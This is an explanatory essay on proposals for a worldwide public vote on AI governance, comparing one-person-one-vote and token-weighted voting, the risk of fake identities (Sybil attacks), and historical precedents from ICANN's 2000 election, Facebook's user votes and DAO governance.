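# Voting on how advanced AI is governed: votes by token, votes by person, and the problem of fake identities

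## The proposal for a worldwide vote on AI

Proposals for a worldwide vote on artificial intelligence (AI) aim to give people in every country a say in how companies and governments build and use the most powerful AI systems. Some would use a ballot, others an online consultation or an elected board, and most leave open who would carry out the result. Nearly all respond to the same complaint, that a handful of companies and a couple of governments are deciding for everybody else.

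The organisers of a worldwide vote on AI would need to decide how many votes each person gets. They could give everyone one vote, or they could give more votes to people who hold more of some digital asset, as many online groups already do. The choice affects how much a cheat could gain by inventing extra voters.

### OpenAI and Sam Altman

The best-known statements come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, as *The New Atlantis* recalled in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company called for public consultation on major decisions about AGI (artificial general intelligence, its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans). It also hoped for a global conversation about how to govern these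 systems and how to share their benefits and access to them.

The plainest commitment came on 22 May 2023, when Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that "people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" for AI systems. Bounds are limits that apply to every user, and defaults are how a system behaves until a user changes its settings. The three men added that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this but planned to experiment.

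In the same post, they separately proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. They did not say whether a worldwide vote would bind this authority. Under their proposals, the world's public might therefore be able to decide how chatbots behave but not to stop a new one from being built.

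Three days later, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten teams $100,000 each to try out a democratic process with at least 500 participants. OpenAI defined such a process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent method. It listed several possible methods, including majority voting, elected representatives and random samples of the population. The questions were about how models should behave, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now". It asked applicants how they would deal with trolling and fake accounts.

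Altman gave different answers that year about who should decide. In March 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told an interviewer that ideally everyone on Earth would deliberate together about where to draw the boundaries, as delegates did at the United States Constitutional Convention. He called this impractical as stated and asked what might come close to it. He also ruled out handing the matter to the United Nations and accepting its decision, because OpenAI was responsible for its product and knew more about what was coming. When Rebecca Jarvis of ABC asked who should set ChatGPT's guardrails, he said society should, but he then described major governments and trusted international institutions writing a governing document for developers. The New Atlantis presented these remarks together. At a conference that June, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, he said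 that the governance of the technology "belongs to humanity as a whole" and that people should not trust one company, and certainly not one person.

The *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023) quoted Altman as saying that people should not trust OpenAI if, years later, it had not worked out how to start "democratizing control". Its signatories argued that this point might be only months away, and they invited the company to help set up a global constituent assembly to write founding rules.

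In January 2024, OpenAI reported on its experiments in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied for the ten grants. Many of the winners found that public opinion on their questions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. The result of a single online ballot could therefore depend on its date and on who was connected. OpenAI also announced a new team to build public input into its models.

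By 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on governments. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, supported public oversight and an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development (work on the most advanced systems) when necessary. They did not mention a worldwide vote. In April 2026, Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted Altman as saying that "we have to work within the democratic process", and noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate AI. The 2023 statements are best read as an aspiration that the company explored with about a million dollars of grants, and they do not commit OpenAI to obey the result of a vote.

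### Worldcoin's claim

Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, now called World, which issues a digital identity, World ID, to people who let a device photograph their irises. The Worldcoin Foundation's July 2023 launch announcement, *Worldcoin Project Launches*, listed "enabling global democratic processes" among the things the project could do if it succeeded. At an OpenAI Forum event late that year, Alex Blania, another co-founder, said he expected global governance over AI systems to become a use for the technology in the medium term. He said Worldcoin made this possible at a large scale.

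At the time the project had about 2.3 million verified users. The claim also covers only part of what a vote requires. Verifying that each voter is a separate human being would help the organisers count people equally, but somebody would still have to write the question, decide who could vote and enforce the result. Critics also doubted the project's motive. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* observed that the project's stated purpose had changed with the fashion since 2019, from redistributing wealth, to bringing new users into cryptocurrency, to telling humans from AI.

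Worldcoin also issues a tradable currency. Kharif and Miller (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman links 2 hot tech trends with his new Worldcoin* that the organisers said holders would have a say in the project's direction. The project thus offered a tool for counting people while planning to give its own investors and users a voice through the coins they held.

### Landemore's plan of August 2026

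The most detailed recent plan comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who advised OpenAI on its 2023 grants. In June 2023 she argued in Fortune, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, for picking citizens at random to govern AI. Her newer essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, starts from a worry that time is short. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI might become radically more powerful within a decade and calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. Landemore noticed that the statement mentioned the public only as a beneficiary. She would still prefer a long process of meetings in as many countries as possible, but since there may be no time for that, she proposes to begin with what is quickest.

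The first tier of her plan is a consultation through chatbots. The companies would use their own AI models to ask people what they want from the technology, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would condense the answers into an interim draft of a global constitution for AI, with separate results by region where opinion diverges. In the second tier, people would deliberate online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and would correct or replace parts of the draft. The third tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, along with referenda where possible. The results would go to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace everything done before.

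She argues for starting with chatbots because they reach so many people. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026 and more than a billion monthly users in June. Google reported more than 900 million monthly users for its Gemini chatbot, and Meta reported a billion for Meta AI. She argues that no government or broadcaster has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once.

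The user counts come from the companies, some are weekly and others monthly, and they can't be added together because many people use more than one of these products. Even a billion users would be only about one person in eight. Landemore concedes that the participants might be unrepresentative and that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations kept those texts and corrected the exclusion.

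She also acknowledges that the models can be biased, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 of them with a values survey covering 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and that some were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. If such models summarise the world's answers without a check, the draft may drift towards the models' own outlook. She proposes having several models work in dialogue, so that their disagreements are recorded, and then having people deliberate.

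As evidence that the first tier can work, Landemore points to experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles drawn from roughly 1,000 Americans. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users across 159 countries in a single week. These experiments show that a company can quickly ask many people open questions, but they are weaker evidence about a consultation with something at stake. Hardly anyone had a reason to pose as many different users to describe how they use Claude, but plenty of people would have a reason to do so if the answers shaped a document meant to limit what AI companies may do. Landemore's essay contains no provision against duplicate or machine-run accounts. A flood of them might be harder to spot in her first tier than in a ballot,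 because the models would produce a summary of opinions instead of a tally that could be audited.

She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades although no court can enforce it. She does not expect the result to be binding like a treaty. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips, but only if a coalition were willing to impose those penalties, and she does not guarantee that one would form.

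An older objection, from The New Atlantis, is that public deliberation is slow and that people cannot deliberate well about something they have not yet seen. The magazine imagined a summit in 1712 at which monarchs and a sample of peasants met to decide the future of the steam engine, and asked how much any of them could have foreseen. Chatbots might speed up deliberation, but they do much less to improve foresight, although Landemore's later tiers would at least let people revise an early answer.

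### No binding vote so far

Nobody appears to have held a binding worldwide vote on AI. OpenAI's pilots and Anthropic's interviews were advisory or exploratory, and Landemore's consultation is still a proposal. The basic reason is that no entity has the democratic legitimacy to make and enforce global decisions, as Blaise Konya wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum when presenting the World Association, a small experiment in global voting. His platform gives each verified person a non-transferable voter ID. It shows that some of the tools for a worldwide vote exist, but it has no authority over any AI company.

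### Accounts, tokens and the Sybil attack

In this debate, an account is whatever the voting system counts or weighs, which may be a login, a registered voter record or a crypto wallet (software for controlling digital assets). One person may have several accounts, and a program can operate an account with no person behind it.

A token is a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Some tokens carry voting rights. In token-weighted voting, an account's weight is proportional to the tokens it holds, so an account with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 times the weight of an account with one. Most of the practical experience with this method comes from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that make decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. Under one-person-one-vote, the rule familiar from national elections, each person has one equal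 vote, whatever they own.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants to gain influence. The attacker might open thousands of accounts by hand or with software. Sybil resistance is the degree to which a system prevents extra identities from bringing extra influence, or makes those identities costly.

### A vote of 100 million people

Suppose the organisers of a worldwide vote asked, "Should training above a set scale stop until outside evaluators approve?" Training is the computation that produces an AI model, scale is the amount of computing power it takes, and outside evaluators are testers who do not work for the developer. OpenAI has floated similar ideas. In June 2023, Altman said that developers of models far above the scale of the day should go through a certification process with external audits and safety tests.

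In the example, 100 million real people vote, once each. Of these, 48 million vote yes and 52 million vote no, so the proposal fails by 4 million votes. Now suppose that one actor who favours the pause registers 4 million extra accounts and votes yes with all of them:

48 million + 4 million = 52 million

The vote is tied, and one more fake account carries the proposal. No real voter has changed their mind. (Under token-weighted voting, the headcount of 48 to 52 would not settle the matter in the first place, because the outcome would turn on how many tokens stood behind each side.)

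The number of fake votes an attacker needs depends on the margin between the two sides, so a large turnout protects a lopsided result much better than a close one. If the real result had been 49.9 million to 50.1 million, 200,000 fake votes would have been enough for a tie. With a billion voters split 48% to 52%, the attacker would need 40 million.

The fraud would not stand out in the published figures either. The 4 million fakes make up about 3.8 percent of the 104 million votes counted, and they raise the yes share from 48 percent to 50. A poll of 1,000 people taken as a check could easily miss that difference, because its margin of error would be about three percentage points. If the vote ran on a platform with a billion monthly users, the reach that Landemore has in mind, the fakes would make up only 0.4 percent of users. They could still reverse the result if all of them voted and only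 one in ten real users did.

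## What a worldwide vote could decide, and who would be entitled to vote

The example of 100 million voters was based on the assumptions that all of them had a right to vote and that the result would have some effect. Supporters of a worldwide vote need an argument for that right and an institution that would act on the result.

### The argument for a global electorate

The usual argument has three steps:

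1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. Decisions about advanced AI affect everyone.
3. So everyone should have a say in decisions about advanced AI.

In political philosophy, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Campaigners often frame this argument as a complaint about consent. In a February 2026 column for Daily Maverick, a South African news site, Steven Boykey Sidley quoted Tristan Harris, who campaigns about the harms of technology, as saying that six people are determining the future of eight billion without asking them. Sidley concluded that the public has a legitimate claim on the governance of any system that shapes billions of lives. He wanted a vote, though he admitted he had no idea what question would be on the ballot.

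A more careful version comes from a dispute about the Internet. In 2000, ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), the non-profit that coordinates the Internet's domain names and addresses, let Internet users around the world elect some of its directors. Ten research teams examined the election in the NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001). They argued that people affected by a policy should "participate or be represented" in making it, and that wider participation makes people less likely to see the result as unfair. The words "or be represented" weaken the case for a ballot, because a parliament or a citizens' assembly could also satisfy the principle.

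### Whom a decision affects

Taken literally, the all-affected principle can't identify the voters in advance, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and that depends on who may vote. In the example, a yes would disrupt the plans of engineers and investors and delay any benefits the halted models might have brought patients, while a no would leave everyone exposed to dangers that the evaluators might have caught. Including everyone whom any possible result might affect would give the vote to far too many people. The US central bank's interest rate decisions affect borrowers in most countries, for example, but few people think Peruvians should vote on them.

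A defender of a worldwide vote can reply that AI differs in scale. Harris claims that the heads of the leading companies privately put the chance of human extinction at 20 percent. If they are even roughly right, a decision to accept that chance affects every living person, so no narrower electorate makes sense. This argument supports a worldwide vote on catastrophic risks, but it is weaker for questions such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice in Norway.

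A rival rule gives the vote only to people who must obey a decision, even if it affects others. It explains national elections fairly well, since citizens elect the people who make the laws they must obey. In the example, however, it would give the vote to the few companies that train models at that scale and leave out everyone they might put at risk.

Equal votes are also an awkward fit when some people have more at stake than others. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee, nine advisers to ICANN's board, proposed in its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) that only domain name owners should vote, partly because they had a tangible interest in the system. Token-weighted voting goes further by giving more voting weight to people who invest more. Under either rule, people who don't own the required asset can't vote, however much a decision affects them.

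Future people are harder to accommodate because they can't vote, though they may live with the results of AI policy for longer than any present voter. Living voters could act as their trustees, or an official guardian could speak for them, but the living would choose that guardian. The decision also partly determines who will exist, so there is no fixed group whose wishes anyone could estimate. These difficulties suggest that a present majority has a weaker claim to make an irreversible choice than one that later voters could undo, though they don't show that present people should have no say. A pause on training looks reversible, but lifting it wouldn't help people who had died waiting for a treatment that the halted models might have found.

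### Governments and experts

Many people would argue that governments already give the public a say. The At-Large Study Committee considered handing ICANN's work to an intergovernmental body. Its members accepted that this might secure legitimacy and some public participation through ordinary government channels, but they rejected the idea because they thought such a body would be worse at involving the Internet's developers and users. By late 2003, Brazil, India, South Africa, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries dissatisfied with ICANN and pushing for the United Nations to step in (Palfrey, 2004, *The End of the Experiment*).

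The case for relying on governments is stronger for AI than for domain names, because a government can legally force a company to stop training a model. The case is weakest where a government doesn't answer to its people, since the all-affected principle requires that people be represented, and a seat for their country doesn't guarantee that. A body that gives each state one vote also gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. A worldwide vote could still be useful alongside governments, as a public instruction that they would have to accept or openly refuse.

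Another objection is that AI is too technical for a mass electorate. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study answered the same objection about the Internet. It pointed out that air traffic control and weather forecasting are also highly technical, yet the experts who run them answer to elected officials. It also showed that much of ICANN's supposedly technical work involved value judgments, as when ICANN chose which new domain endings to allow, set up a tribunal for trademark disputes and wrote contracts meant to promote competition.

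The example question mixes technical judgments with judgments about values. Specialists should judge how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, but how much danger people should accept in return for faster medical research isn't a matter for specialists. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, drew a similar line for assemblies. Xiyue thought citizens were well suited to saying what a society values and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, special knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that citizens had set beforehand. The same division applies to a mass vote, perhaps more strictly, because voters who spend five minutes on a ballot learn less than assembly members who hear evidence for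 weeks.

### People who are offline or not free to choose

An online vote leaves out people without an internet connection. OpenAI's grant winners had trouble reaching people with poor internet access, which suggests that a chatbot consultation would leave them out too. In ICANN's election, 130 people voted in all of Africa. The missing voters aren't a random sample of humanity, so a larger turnout among connected people wouldn't correct the result. Organisers would need paper ballots, polling stations or home visits, all of which require the help of governments.

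Some of those governments also control what their citizens read, or punish them for dissent. Suppose that 10 million of the 100 million voters in the example live in such a country, and that they would split evenly if left alone. Without them, the count is 43 million yes and 47 million no. If their government persuades or frightens nine in ten of them into voting yes, the totals become:

43 million + 9 million = 52 million yes

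47 million + 1 million = 48 million no

The proposal now passes, although every voter is a real person who voted once. A switched vote changes the margin by two and a fake vote changes it by one, so 2 million switched votes would have produced the tie that took 4 million fakes. A secret ballot protects people from punishment for how they vote much better than it protects them from propaganda. Excluding the country would avoid the problem, but it would penalize people for having a bad government.

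### Four meanings of "a say"

Even if everyone should have a say, the argument doesn't settle how much power that gives them. "A say" can mean at least four powers:

- **Setting the agenda:** choosing which questions go to a vote, and in what words.
- **Advising:** giving an opinion that the people in charge may ignore.
- **Vetoing:** stopping a proposal that someone else has made.
- **Binding:** making a decision that others must carry out.

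Agenda power, the power to choose and word the question, can determine whether a vote has any effect. The example question refers to training "above a set scale". If whoever set the scale put it above the largest model anyone planned to build, even a large majority for yes would change nothing. OpenAI drew up the list of sample questions for its 2023 pilots.

ICANN is a well-documented case of a body that invited public advice without being bound by it. Palfrey, then at Harvard, reviewed about 100,000 messages that the public sent to ICANN's online forums between 1998 and 2003, and compared the comments on four subjects with the board's decisions. Commenters overwhelmingly opposed a waiting-list service for domain names proposed by VeriSign, the company that ran the registry, but the board approved it. Comments on new domain endings showed no clear relation to the board's choices. The board's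 decisions more closely matched the advice of ICANN's own constituent bodies and hired reviewers. McLaughlin (2003), in *The Virtues of Deliberative Policymaking*, replied that Palfrey had studied a small and misleading part of ICANN, which was never meant to work by majority opinion. McLaughlin had been ICANN's chief policy officer, but Palfrey also conceded that the forums were among the least important ways to take part. A formal vote with a published count would be harder to ignore than comments, though Facebook later ignored one.

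A veto depends on what happens if nobody acts. In the example, training continues unless voters stop it, so a tie leaves it running. If the ballot instead asked whether developers may train above the set scale, and permission required a majority, a tie among the same voters with the same opinions would leave it forbidden.

### Who would carry out the result

Suppose the yes side wins an honest vote by 52 million to 48 million and one developer carries on training. The organisers couldn't stop it, because they would have no inspectors, courts or control over its data centres. The developer's home government could stop it by law, and the countries that supply its chips or house its computers could do so to some extent. If the home government also refused to act, other states would be left with the kind of penalties Landemore suggested, such as withholding chips or joint research, and would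 have to accept the resulting losses themselves.

A single developer's refusal to comply would matter more after a vote to pause AI development than after most votes. That developer could create the danger the pause was meant to prevent. It would also gain ground on the companies that obeyed, which would give them a reason to resume development. If a company ignored a worldwide decision about how chatbots should talk about religion, its competitors could still comply, and their users would get what the voters wanted.

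A vote's results are much easier to carry out when the institution holding the vote already controls what is being voted on. ICANN managed the central directory of the Internet's domain names, so the people its voters elected could take their seats on its board. (The NGO and Academic ICANN Study warned, however, that providers or governments could set up a rival directory if they stopped regarding ICANN as legitimate.) Altman's 2016 idea of an elected board for OpenAI would have had the same advantage, but the board could have governed only one company.

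### ICANN's worldwide election of 2000

ICANN was founded in 1998 to take over work that the United States government had supervised. Nine of the 19 seats on its board were meant for representatives of ordinary Internet users, whom it called the at-large membership. In March 2000, after a long argument about whether users should only elect a council that would choose the directors, the board agreed to let them elect five directors themselves, one for each region of the world. Membership was free to anyone with an email address and a postal address, but *ICANN Elections Open To Public* (Stuart, 2000) reported that members had to be at least 16.

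ICANN checked its voters by post. Applicants filled in an online form between 25 February and 31 July, and ICANN then mailed a personal identification number (PIN) to the address on the form. To activate their membership, they had to enter the PIN on the website by early September. Members voted online from 1 to 10 October and could rank the candidates in their region. Before accepting a ballot, the contractor, Election.com, checked the voter's PIN with ICANN's computers.

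The fullest account is the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* by the Carter Center, which observes elections around the world. According to the report, ICANN had expected at most about 20,000 people to register and had decided that 5,000 would be enough to make the election valid. About 158,000 registered, 76,183 of them activated their membership, and 34,035 voted. Palfrey calculated that the voters were 45 percent of those eligible, 22 percent of those who had started to register, and less than 0.01 percent of the world's estimated 375 million Internet users.

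Some of the losses were due to undelivered mail. ICANN had addressed all its letters in the Latin alphabet, and letters came back, especially from China. Other people presumably lost interest. A late rush of applications, mainly from Asia, overwhelmed the server, and the Carter Center (2000) said that quite possibly thousands of people had been unable to register.

| Region | Activated members | Votes cast | Turnout |
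|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40% |

Since each region elected one director, a vote in Africa carried about 136 times the weight of a vote in Asia-Pacific. The designers had accepted this kind of inequality because they feared that on a single worldwide ballot, voters from rich regions or from one populous country would win every seat.

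Registration drives largely explain the differences in membership. In Germany, the weekly *Der Spiegel* ran what the journalist Declan McCullagh called a kind of voter-registration campaign (message forwarded by beeline, 2000, in *ICANN at-large members sorted by country, as of May 22*). Media coverage raised registration in Japan, China, Korea and Taiwan, and the Carter Center's observer believed much of it was state-sponsored. He also cited later findings by a Japanese non-governmental organisation that a company and government agencies in Japan had apparently solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. The Berkman Center's notes of a panel held that November, *At Large Membership & Elections* (2000), mention a rumour that people would get a free computer for registering.

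Masanobu Katoh of Japan won the Asia-Pacific seat with 13,913 votes, more than were cast in all of Europe. Those votes would have given him 41 percent of the total on a single worldwide ballot. Even without fake voters, a country whose companies, officials and newspapers urged people to register could outvote countries where hardly anyone had heard of the election.

The Carter Center's observer, Charles Costello, nevertheless thought the election acceptable. He had sat on the committee that designed it, and he acknowledged that this part of his work was not truly independent observation. That makes his criticisms more credible. He wrote that a determined person could fairly easily register several times under different email addresses, and that an organised group could do so often enough to change the outcome. Several members could legitimately share one address, as families do. People in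 Asia had apparently registered in batches, so some of them may have been voting for others. In his view the system relied on good faith, and some people argued that the real safeguard was that so little was at stake. A vote on whether to halt the training of the most valuable AI models would lack that safeguard because much more would be at stake.

The election did give outsiders some influence over the agenda. An early draft of the rules would have required candidates not chosen by ICANN's nominating committee to show support from 10 percent of registered members, but the board reduced this to 2 percent. Two outside candidates, Andy Mueller-Maguhn and Karl Auerbach, then won in Europe and North America respectively. Both were outspoken critics of ICANN's management. But the five elected directors held just over a quarter of the seats and could not pass or block a decision by themselves.

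ICANN never held another such election. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study recommended keeping an open membership, confirmed by post, and letting members elect nine directors. The At-Large Study Committee, of which Costello was by then a vice-chair, disagreed. It had found no way to run a purely online election among holders of email addresses with "even moderate confidence" that it had prevented fraud or capture, meaning control by a well-organised interest. It thought checking by post could ruin ICANN's finances if the electorate grew, and proposed that owners of domain names pay a fee and elect six directors.

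They also saw that the rest of the board might later abolish the elected seats, and asked for a supermajority rule to prevent it. A two-thirds requirement would not have stopped the other 13 directors, who would have made up 68 percent of the board.

The board adopted neither plan. In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, proposed a restructuring that moved away from direct elections, and the board followed his general direction even though nearly all the public comments opposed it. The elected directors' terms ended on 15 December 2002, and an advisory committee took over speaking for users. Palfrey described a harsh interpretation, in which the board had offered a few powerless seats to quiet its critics and withdrew them when it could. McLaughlin defended ICANN by arguing that a thinly staffed technical coordinator could not reasonably be expected to build a global democracy. The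 costs and the danger of fraud were real, so the harsh interpretation can't be the whole explanation. But the board weighed them itself, and the voters had not elected most of its members.

### Facebook's user votes, 2009 to 2012

Facebook put changes to its terms of use to a vote of its users and promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30 percent of active users took part. Otherwise, the result was advisory.

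| Vote | Votes cast | Approximate turnout | Votes needed to bind | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | Adopted the new terms that voters backed |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | about 250 million | Went ahead with its changes |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | about 300 million | Adopted changes that voters rejected |

Facebook's 2009 vote followed a backlash against its terms. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, the company said it would accept the result despite the low turnout if an outside auditor confirmed the count, and would consider lowering the 30 percent turnout requirement. The requirement was still in force in June 2012. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* put the number of votes needed at 253.5 million, based on Facebook's latest published figure for active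 users.

Facebook's last user vote on its governance documents ran for seven days in December 2012. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88 percent, wanted to keep the existing documents. Facebook adopted the new ones the same day it announced this result. The new documents also abolished the voting system, as *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (ABC News, 2012) pointed out.

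Facebook's explanation was low turnout. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the company had already been looking for alternatives because so few people voted. Schrage wrote that Facebook had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. He said it had learned more from written comments, which had led it to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies.

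Turnout may well have been low because most users didn't care, but it may also have been low because users who knew that 300 million people had to vote saw little reason to bother. The turnout figures don't show which explanation is right. When a turnout threshold can't be met, the organiser can choose whether to follow the result. Facebook followed a non-binding result in 2009, when voters supported its new terms, and overrode one in December 2012, when they opposed its proposed changes.

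### Turnout conditions

Organisers set turnout conditions because a tiny group can otherwise decide for everyone, as when 67 voters chose ICANN's director for Africa. But the condition Facebook used has a well-known flaw, since opponents of a proposal may do better by not voting. If 29 percent of the electorate votes yes and nobody votes no, the result is not binding. If another 2 percent vote no, turnout rises to 31 percent and the proposal passes. Organisers could instead require the winning side alone to reach a certain share of the electorate, so that a no vote can never help the yes side.

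A turnout condition also depends on which total the percentage is taken from. Thirty percent of the world's eight billion people is 2.4 billion, which is 24 times the turnout in the example and more than two and a half times the number of weekly users that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in February 2026. Organisers would be tempted to count only registered people, which makes the condition far easier to meet but also easier to sabotage. Suppose that 100 million people register and 31 million vote, just enough to make the result binding. An opponent could make it only advisory without casting any fraudulent votes, by adding 4 million fake accounts to the register and so reducing the turnout to 31 million out of 104 million, or 29.8 percent.

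## Votes weighted by tokens

Fake accounts can sabotage a turnout requirement only if organisers count accounts. In token-weighted voting, organisers count tokens, so an account with no tokens adds nothing to the votes cast or to the total eligible to vote.

### One vote, step by step

Most large DAOs copy the procedure of Compound, a lending service that runs on a blockchain (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026, *Concave is the New Linear*). Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million tokens and a member wants to lower a fee.

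1. Holders delegate their voting weight to an account, which may be their own or someone else's, and keep the tokens. Ana holds 3,000 tokens and delegates to Ben. Ben holds 20,000 and delegates to himself, so he can cast 23,000 votes.
2. An account with more than a minimum weight submits the proposal, along with the program code that will carry it out.
3. After a short delay, the system takes a snapshot, a record of all balances and delegations at one moment.
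4. Accounts vote for or against, or abstain, over several days.
5. If a majority is in favour and the vote meets the quorum (the minimum number of tokens that must take part), the proposal waits out a fixed delay called a timelock. Then the code runs.

The snapshot fixes everyone's weight for the whole vote. If Ana sells her tokens on the second day, Ben still casts 23,000 votes, and the buyer can't vote with them until the next proposal. An attacker therefore has to hold tokens at the moment of the snapshot but can sell them immediately afterwards.

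The last step avoids the problem that ICANN's and Facebook's voters had, since no board has to agree to carry out the result. But the code can only change what it controls, such as a fee or the contents of a treasury, so it couldn't switch off a data centre.

### Why splitting tokens gains nothing

Suppose an attacker with 1,000 tokens spreads them over ten accounts. Each account casts 100 votes, and the total is still 1,000. For any number of accounts n, with balances w₁ to wₙ, the attacker's votes are

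w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = w

where w is the number of tokens the attacker started with. In practice the attacker does slightly worse, because moving tokens and voting from each account usually costs a fee. Bennett and colleagues prove that splitting never helps under this rule. Organisers therefore don't need to know who owns an account, or whether a human being owns it at all.

Splitting tokens among several accounts leaves a holder's total voting weight unchanged only if weight rises in exact proportion to holdings. If weight rises more slowly, as under quadratic weighting, a holder gains weight by splitting. Proportional weighting doesn't stop one person from owning most of the tokens.

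### Arguments for counting tokens

The most common defence of token-weighted voting compares a DAO with a company. Like a share, a governance token usually carries both a vote and a financial interest. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) develops this parallel. If holders approve a foolish change, the price of their tokens falls, and the people who cast the most votes lose the most money. This is a good argument when the damage falls on the token, but a poor one when it falls on people who don't own any.

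Token votes also cost little to run. Nobody has to post a PIN to each voter, as ICANN did, and many DAOs vote on a platform called Snapshot that charges voters no network fee. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, criticizes the method and wants online groups to give each person one vote. But the slides for his talk *Towards Real Democratic DAOs* (2024) describe systems that share out influence by wealth as "largely solved" and those that share it out by person as "largely unsolved".

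People can also vote by token anonymously. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 large DAOs and found that 34 let holders register to vote without giving their names, 12 required no registration, and only two checked identities. One of those two, the lending project Goldfinch, lets anyone hold tokens but verifies people before they vote, and only 0.43 percent of its tokens are registered. The other, Nexus Mutual, verifies people before they can hold tokens, and 72 percent of its tokens are registered. An identity check seems to put off fewer people when they already have to pass it to hold tokens.

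Anonymity could matter in a worldwide vote because some voters live under governments that punish dissent. But votes on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so an official who connects an account to its owner can read that person's whole voting record.

### Arguments against it

Ford calls token-weighted voting "one dollar, one vote". He argues that entrenched wealth will dominate such votes and defeat real solutions to problems like climate change. The method also conflicts with the all-affected principle, because people without tokens have no vote even on decisions that affect them.

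Few token holders vote. Bennett and colleagues cite research that put participation at about 5 percent of circulating tokens. In the 36 DAOs that require registration, Pahari and colleagues found that holders had registered an average of 21 percent of outstanding tokens. Outstanding tokens exclude those still in the DAO's treasury or locked up for staff and investors.

Another cause, besides apathy, is that many people leave their tokens on an exchange, where they can trade them easily, or deposit them in lending programs that have no voting function. On average, large exchanges held more than 10 percent of outstanding tokens. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than holders had registered to vote.

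It isn't clear who should vote with tokens held on an exchange. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap, a trading service governed by token holders. After a public outcry it withdrew and said it had registered by mistake. Lido, another of the 48 DAOs, doesn't require voters to register. Pahari and colleagues report that Binance holds the most Lido tokens and could guarantee the outcome of Lido's votes. Those tokens presumably belong to customers, most of whom have never thought about Lido's governance.

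Low turnout also makes control cheaper. In the DAO with 10 million tokens, a turnout of 5 percent means 500,000 tokens vote. Even if all of them oppose a proposal, an attacker who votes another 500,001 tokens, just over 5 percent of the supply, can pass it if the total meets the quorum.

### How concentrated the votes are

Pahari and colleagues chose 48 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain with the largest treasuries, open membership and recent votes, and recorded their balances on 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

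The votes people actually cast are also concentrated among a few voters. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, covers 570 DAOs that voted through Snapshot between July 2020 and September 2024. On average, the three largest voters cast 67.6 percent of the votes. The median number of voters was 28, and a few popular DAOs raised the average to 363. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, in which voters who each had more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power.

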